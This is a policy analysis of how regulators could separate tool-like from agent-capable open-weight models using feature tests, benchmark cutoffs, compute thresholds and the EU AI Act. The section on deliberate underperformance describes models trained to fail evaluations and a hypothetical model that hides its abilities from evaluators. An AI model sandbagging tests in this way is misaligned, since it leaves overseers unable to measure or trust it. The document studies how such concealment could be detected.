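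Training can add new abilities as well as make existing ones reliable. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) use "elicitation" for training that makes a model more likely to show behaviour it could already produce within a practical budget, and "creation" for training that brings new behaviour within reach. Some abilities are rare on a single attempt but appear under repeated sampling. Others require a chain of unlikely steps, so they would seldom appear even after many attempts.

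On 42.5% of BFCL tasks, the post-trained version of Ministral 3 3B succeeded where its base version had failed all 128 attempts. On 33.0% of WebShop tasks, the base version of Gemma 4 31B succeeded where its post-trained version never did. A regulator therefore can't learn what training would add by running the original weights many times, and can miss what the original could do by testing the trained model.

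Aguirre's definition covers what someone can easily make a system do, so for his purpose it matters how hard the training is, not whether it created the ability or brought it out. Setting up SWE-Master's pipeline takes skill, but if one team succeeds and publishes the trained weights, anyone can download them. The effort of one capable team is then a better guide to the abilities people will have access to than the effort of a typical user.

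Testers could account for elicitation effort in the score by fine-tuning every borderline model on the same fixed set of trajectories, then testing it on private tasks. This would cost more than an ordinary benchmark run and would still give only a lower bound on capability. But it would identify models like Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which perform poorly in an agent loop but can quickly learn to work in one.

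### Deliberate underperformance

A developer that wants its model classed as a tool could train it to write tool calls that the official scaffold cannot read, give up early, or make mistakes on tasks that look like the benchmark. Users would recover the full ability with a different prompt or a little training. Shah and colleagues give the possibility of such tampering as one reason for active elicitation, and METR made the same point in its 2024 guidelines. A tester who changes the prompt and fine-tunes the model is more likely to catch a model trained to fail under one fixed prompt.

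Models that nobody has tampered with can show the same warning signs. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored zero on simple function calls because of the settings used. A capable model that has not been trained to use tools also normally improves suddenly after slight fine-tuning. On a third of WebShop tasks, the base version of Gemma 4 31B succeeds where the released version always fails, so a gap like this does not prove tampering either. A tester can find the hidden ability without determining what the developer intended, and finding the ability is enough for a cutoff.

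A model might also deliberately underperform on a test without its developer's knowledge. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that pursues a goal its designers do not want and appears harmless whenever they evaluate it. Training the model on successful runs may still bring out the hidden ability, but a tester couldn't be sure that it had.

### How much effort is enough

A tester can stop as soon as a model passes the cutoff on clean tasks, but it is harder to know when to accept a failure. Shah and colleagues point out that some further improvement is always possible, so elicitation has no natural end. They consider putting in more effort, adjusted for quality, than an attacker probably would, but judge this too conservative and a poor use of safety researchers' time. They conclude that the appropriate amount of effort "remains an open question".

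Developers also have to decide how much elicitation effort is enough in their own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for its argument that its elicitation matches what attackers could do. The company's policy lists fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and groups of cooperating agents, and ties the effort to the resources of the attackers it expects. The reviewers wanted it to specify those resources and how much computing power it uses for fine-tuning. A legal test would need the same figures, because otherwise two laboratories could follow the rule and still put in very different amounts of effort.

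METR proposed a way to estimate what moderate elicitation effort would achieve without making the full effort. The evaluator does some basic elicitation, then separates the remaining failures by whether more elicitation would probably fix them. Suppose a model solves 42 of 100 tasks. In 12 of the failures it chose a sensible action but formatted the tool call wrongly or stopped before checking its work, and in 46 it never found a workable plan. If the evaluator counts the 12 as successes, the score rises to 54 and the model passes a 50% cutoff.

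This approach takes less work than repairing every failure, and it suits open-weight models, whose users will repair the easy ones anyway. But it replaces part of the measurement with the evaluator's opinion. If only seven of the 12 failures look easy to fix, the score is 49 and the model is classified as a tool. METR based the guidelines on its qualitative experience evaluating models, and recommended that evaluators report any red flags and attest to the overall validity of the result. METR's *autonomy evals guide* describes the approach as a reasonable attempt to balance safety against cost. For a rule with legal consequences, at least two evaluators should sort the failures independently, using categories the regulator published beforehand.

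The regulator also has to choose the number of attempts. At three dollars per attempt, eight attempts at each of Pro V2's 642 tasks would cost about $15,000, and 128 would cost nearly $250,000. Oh and colleagues estimated the Sharpening Tax from eight attempts on half the tasks and from 32 attempts on the other half, and the two estimates ranked the model pairs similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A tester could therefore use eight attempts to find the models likely to gain most from retries, and pay for more only where the extra successes could change a model's class.

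## Score cutoffs in regulation, and combined with feature tests

No regulator appears to sort open-weight models into tools and agents by benchmark score. The closest law is the European Union's AI Act, which puts extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models and lets the European Commission identify them partly by benchmarks.

### What the AI Act provides

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, assessed with tools that include benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111*, which gives the reasoning behind the rule, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point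 operations, the basic calculations of machine learning.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes the procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the class if the Commission rejects the argument. The Commission can itself designate a model, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

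The Act has no separate category for agents. In its FAQ, the European Commission explains that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to agents, and that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when officials designate it under Annex XIII. The Act therefore already uses a numerical threshold for the automatic presumption and features for decisions on individual models.

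Article 51 also lets the Commission change the compute threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are binding rules it can adopt without a new law. It does not appear to have adopted a benchmark threshold by December 2026. The only number in Article 51, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, is the compute figure, which is contested. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed that figure within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. The Act's scientific panel, which advises on enforcement, was still scoping its initial work on evaluations when it met on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

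The Commission's AI Office would enforce any benchmark rule. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August the office has been able to demand technical documentation, run its own evaluations and issue fines. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. That is a small team for measurements like METR's, which take at least a week or two per model.

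### A proposed benchmark rule

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) gives the most detailed design for such a rule. The three outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. It targets general capability rather than agency, but it addresses most of the practical problems that a cutoff for agents would raise.

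They proposed six benchmarks:

- **MMLU-Pro** has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each.
- **GPQA-diamond** has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour.
- **MATH-level-5** contains the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark.
- **HumanEval** has short programming exercises.
- **SWE-bench Verified**, cut to 50 tasks, tests agents on code repair.
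- **MLE-bench**, also in a reduced version, tests agents on machine-learning engineering.

A benchmark qualifies if it is widely accepted, adds to the range of skills covered, is publicly available and is not saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. It should also be affordable, and they suggest a limit of $1,000 and three days of one person's work. A full run of SWE-Bench Pro V2 costs about $1,900, so it would exceed that limit. Reducing SWE-bench Verified to 50 tasks makes its scores less precise.

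For the two agent benchmarks, they would require a scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and an editing tool. They do not ask for the best possible scaffold, because the rule depends only on relative differences between models. That is reasonable for finding the most advanced models, but a cutoff for agent capability could misclassify a model like Inkling, whose score depends on the scaffold.

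#### From six scores to one

To combine the benchmarks, Hobbhahn and colleagues use *principal component analysis*, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. The regulator keeps a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. It subtracts the column's average from each score and divides by the column's spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores does not dominate. The method then gives each benchmark a weight, and a model's weighted sum, called PC1, serves as its general-capability score.

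The worked example covers 33 models and only the first four benchmarks, none of which is agentic. In the analysis, GPQA-diamond has the largest weight, 3.27, followed by MMLU-Pro with 2.60, MATH-level-5 with 2.30 and HumanEval with 1.98. A model's PC1 is the weighted sum of its four scores, written as fractions, minus 5.25.

The cutoff is the PC1 score of a reference model, which the regulator would choose on legal, policy and risk grounds. The analysis illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose scores of 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% give a PC1 of 0.99. It describes a stronger model, such as o1 or Claude Sonnet 4, as a more realistic choice by July 2025. Lawmakers can easily explain a reference model, but the cutoff is a convention, and the analysis does not show that risk begins at GPT-4o's score.

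Once the scores are on a common scale, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26% of the total, so a plain average would rank the models in nearly the same order. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simpler version like this for regulators who want a score that more people can follow. The first principal component (PC1) accounts for 69% of the variation in the table. The remaining 31% reflects differences between models that a single general score leaves out, which could include differences in agent ability if the agent benchmarks were added.

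An average score can also fail to distinguish agent-capable models from others, even when it includes agentic benchmarks. If all six benchmarks count equally, a model that scores 90% on the four ordinary ones and zero on the two agentic ones averages 60%, the same as a model that scores 45% on the ordinary ones and 90% on the agentic ones. A rule meant to identify agent-capable models would need a separate minimum score on the agentic benchmarks.

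#### Early exit, updates and gaming

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money, so Hobbhahn and colleagues drop weak models early. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro gets no further tests. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with suggested minimums of 40% and 45% respectively, and only those that pass go on to HumanEval and the expensive agent tests.

This works well for its purpose when applied to their own table. If a model must meet both minimums, 19 of the 33 models drop out after MMLU-Pro and three more after the next two tests. The remaining 11 include all nine that score at or above GPT-4o. It would be much worse as a filter for agents. Qwen2.5-7B scores 56.6% on MMLU-Pro and would drop out immediately. A version trained to act as an agent would probably drop out too, before anyone had seen it use a tool.

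They recommend revising the benchmarks, cutoff and test instructions every six months. When the cutoff rises, some models drop out of the class. This suits a law about the most advanced models better than a rule about agents, because "most advanced" is relative by definition.

The proposal relies partly on reputation to deter deliberate underperformance, since a developer that reports weak results makes its product look weak. It would also ban training on the test questions to raise or lower a score, and statistical analysis or whistleblowers are expected to reveal violations. If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods a developer claims to have used, the regulator's result counts. This would catch a false report, but not a developer that used a poor scaffold and truthfully reported it, unless the regulator had prescribed a better one.

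### Thirty-three models in the worked example

Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, are clearly above GPT-4o in the example but are poor to middling agents by the measures in earlier sections. Qwen2.5-72B solved 11.3% of SWE-bench Verified, and METR estimated its 50% time horizon at five minutes. A general-capability cutoff set at GPT-4o would flag it, but almost any sensible cutoff for agents would not.

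DeepSeek-R1 shows the opposite error. It ranked 31st of the 33 models, well below the much smaller Llama 3 8B, because it kept running out of tokens before answering. METR tested the same model as an agent and found a horizon of 35 minutes. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the example as a proof of concept with known failures, and warn that the table may contain similar cases. QwQ-32B-Preview is probably one, since it scored 80.5% on HumanEval but only 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would give about 10%.

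Some scores look too high. Llama 2 7B, an old and weak model, has 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. This is hardly believable, and may be one of the few missing values that the researchers estimated statistically. Such errors don't undermine the method, but early exit makes them more serious. DeepSeek-R1, with a score of 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, would have exited after one test, and no later result could have corrected the mistake. A regulator should at least read some of a model's answers before dismissing it, and treat any score below chance as a testing error.

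Hobbhahn and colleagues checked the robustness of the models' ranking. They added random errors to every score, removed benchmarks and removed models, then compared the new ranking with the old one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points gave 0.91, which means that 23 of the 528 pairs among the 33 models swapped order. Removing any one benchmark gave 0.91 to 0.93, and weights calculated from only three of the models gave 0.81 on average.

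They concluded that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes. That seems right for ranking models, but the reliability of a cutoff also depends on how many models score near it, and several in this table do. If each benchmark score had a random error of 2.5 points, the error in PC1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.13. Mistral Large, which scores 0.05 below GPT-4o, would then be above the cutoff about a third of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B, which scores 0.12 above GPT-4o, would fall below it almost one time in five. Adding agent benchmarks would increase the noise, since scores on a 50-task test can have a standard deviation of 7 points.

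### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The compute threshold avoids this noise because it doesn't require running the model. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it is the best initial filter for general-purpose models, because training compute correlates with capability, developers can calculate it before training ends, and outsiders can partly check it. They also called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and argued that crossing the threshold should trigger notification and closer evaluation rather than determine which safeguards a model needs.

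The figure is hard to check. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes two ways to estimate compute, from the hardware used or from the model's parameters. A common formula for the second method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would come to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, somewhat below the Act's threshold. Anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters, but outsiders rely on the developer to disclose the amount of training data. The study also notes problems with complex architectures and undeclared training runs.

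A more basic weakness of using compute to identify agent-capable models is that agent training can add very little to the total, even though the Act counts fine-tuning. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 agent runs. If each contains 50,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for one pass would take about 5 × 10^19 operations by the same formula, roughly one two-hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Yet training of this kind can raise a model's SWE-bench score by tens of points.

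*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two further kinds of threshold. A *capability threshold* states what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards. A *risk threshold* states how much risk is too much, such as a certain increase in the chance of a large cyberattack. Risk thresholds are better grounded, but no one can yet estimate the risks reliably, so the paper advises companies to use them to help set capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on the latter. On this view, compute is used to choose which models to examine, capability tests are used to examine them, and a judgement about risk helps set the capability threshold.

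A benchmark cutoff for agents is a capability threshold with no demonstrated link to harm. Nobody has shown, for example, that the harm from open-weight models rises at 50% on SWE-bench or at a one-hour time horizon. The available benchmarks may also miss the abilities that matter most. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks with the capabilities listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Tests of multi-step work come closer to these abilities than question sets do, but a high score for fixing Django code is still indirect evidence of them.

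### Feature tests and scores side by side

| | Feature test | Score cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per model | Probably under an hour of reading | Up to about $1,900 for one run of SWE-Bench Pro V2, and more for several scaffolds |
| Earliest use | Before training, from the developer's plans | When the weights exist |
| Reliance on disclosure | Almost total | Low, since anyone can run the weights |
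| Simplest way to avoid the agent class | Leave tool training out of the model card | Make the model fail under the official scaffold |
| Typical false positive | FunctionGemma | A coding model that has memorised the fixes |
| Typical false negative | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B before further training |

The difference in timing matters especially for open-weight models, because a developer that has to wait for a benchmark score can't publish in the meantime. With a feature test, it can know a year ahead that agent duties will apply. This favours feature tests for new models from large developers, who know their own training recipes and whom a regulator can penalise for lying about them.

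For the thousands of models already published, scores are more practical than criteria based on training history. Their developers may be anonymous or may have stopped maintaining the files, and no one can make them reconstruct a training history, but a regulator can still run the weights. Testing every modified copy would be difficult because there are so many. A regulator could instead test the original models and let each copy inherit its original's class unless there is some sign of further agent training, such as a new tool-call format or a model card that mentions it. This rule would miss copies whose makers don't disclose the training, so the regulator would also have to test popular copies at random.

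Developers can easily game both feature tests and score cutoffs. Avoiding a feature test can take no more than leaving a sentence out of the model card, though a developer that sells its model as an agent would also have to hide the feature from customers. Suppressing a benchmark score takes some technical work, and careful elicitation may still reveal the model's ability.

### Flagging on either test or on both

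Since the two methods make different errors, a regulator might use them together. Suppose a feature test has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a score test has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity. These figures are hypothetical because nobody has measured either test against a good reference list.

If the two tests err independently, a rule that flags a model when *either* test does will miss an agent-capable model only when both tests miss it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Its sensitivity is therefore 98%. The rule leaves a tool unflagged only when neither test flags it, so its specificity is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%. A rule that requires *both* tests to flag a model has a sensitivity of 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% and a specificity of 1 − 0.05 × 0.15, or about 99%.

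Among 200 models of which 40 are agent-capable, the expected results are:

| Rule | Agents flagged | Agents missed | Tools wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature test alone | 32 | 8 | 8 | 80% |
| Score test alone | 36 | 4 | 24 | 60% |
| Either test | 39.2 | 0.8 | 30.8 | 56% |
| Both tests | 28.8 | 11.2 | 1.2 | 96% |

Requiring both tests to flag a model looks best in the last column, but it lets 11 agent-capable models circulate as approved tools. It is also the easier rule to evade, since a developer has to defeat only one test and can choose the easier one. Flagging on either test suits a regulator who worries mainly about irreversible release. Its main drawback is the 31 false positives, which the AI Act's approach to presumptions would reduce. A developer whose model was flagged by one test could present evidence that it does not work as an agent,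 but would bear the burden of proof. That is realistic for a company, but less so for a hobbyist who has published a small variation on someone else's model.

Requiring both tests costs less than flagging models on either one. A regulator would naturally run the cheap feature test on all 200 models first, which flags 40 of them. At $1,900 per model, running the score test on just those 40 costs about $76,000, but then only models that meet both tests are flagged. Flagging on either test means running the score test on the other 160 models instead, for about $304,000. Clearing models early has the same effect as requiring both tests, because every stage that can clear a model adds a chance to miss an agent-capable one. Three stages that each keep 95% of the agent-capable models together keep only 86%, if their errors are independent. When a budget forces a regulator to clear models early,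 the tests used to clear them should therefore have very low minimums, and at least one should involve tool use.

### Why the errors may overlap

All the combined figures assume that the two tests err independently, which is doubtful. A model without documented tool training often lacks a standard format for tool calls, so a feature test misses it, and an official scaffold may also fail to parse its calls. The base models that Oh and colleagues tested with and without a lenient parser fit this description.

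The effect of such overlap is easy to calculate. If the misses of the two tests have a correlation of *r*, both miss the same agent-capable model with probability

`0.2 × 0.1 + r × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.02 + 0.12r`

With a correlation of 0.3, 5.6% of agents are missed by both tests, so flagging on either test has a sensitivity of 94.4% instead of 98%. In the worst case, the feature test misses every agent that the score test misses, and sensitivity is 90%. The feature test would then add only false alarms.

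The two tests can also share false positives. Small models trained for function calling have the features used to sort models, and some also score very high on BFCL, so both tests could flag a model that is a weak agent on long tasks. Requiring both would then remove fewer errors than the table suggests. A feature test would be better combined with a coding benchmark or a task horizon than with BFCL. Running the score test with a lenient parser would reduce false negatives by catching models that miss the cutoff only because of an unusual format.

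Measuring how much the two tests' errors overlap requires agent-capable models that the feature test misses, and a reference list would contain few of them. A list with 40 agent-capable models would include about eight. If the score test caught seven of those eight, its true detection rate on such models could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 98%, so the sensitivity of flagging models that either test identifies could be as low as 91% or close to 100%.
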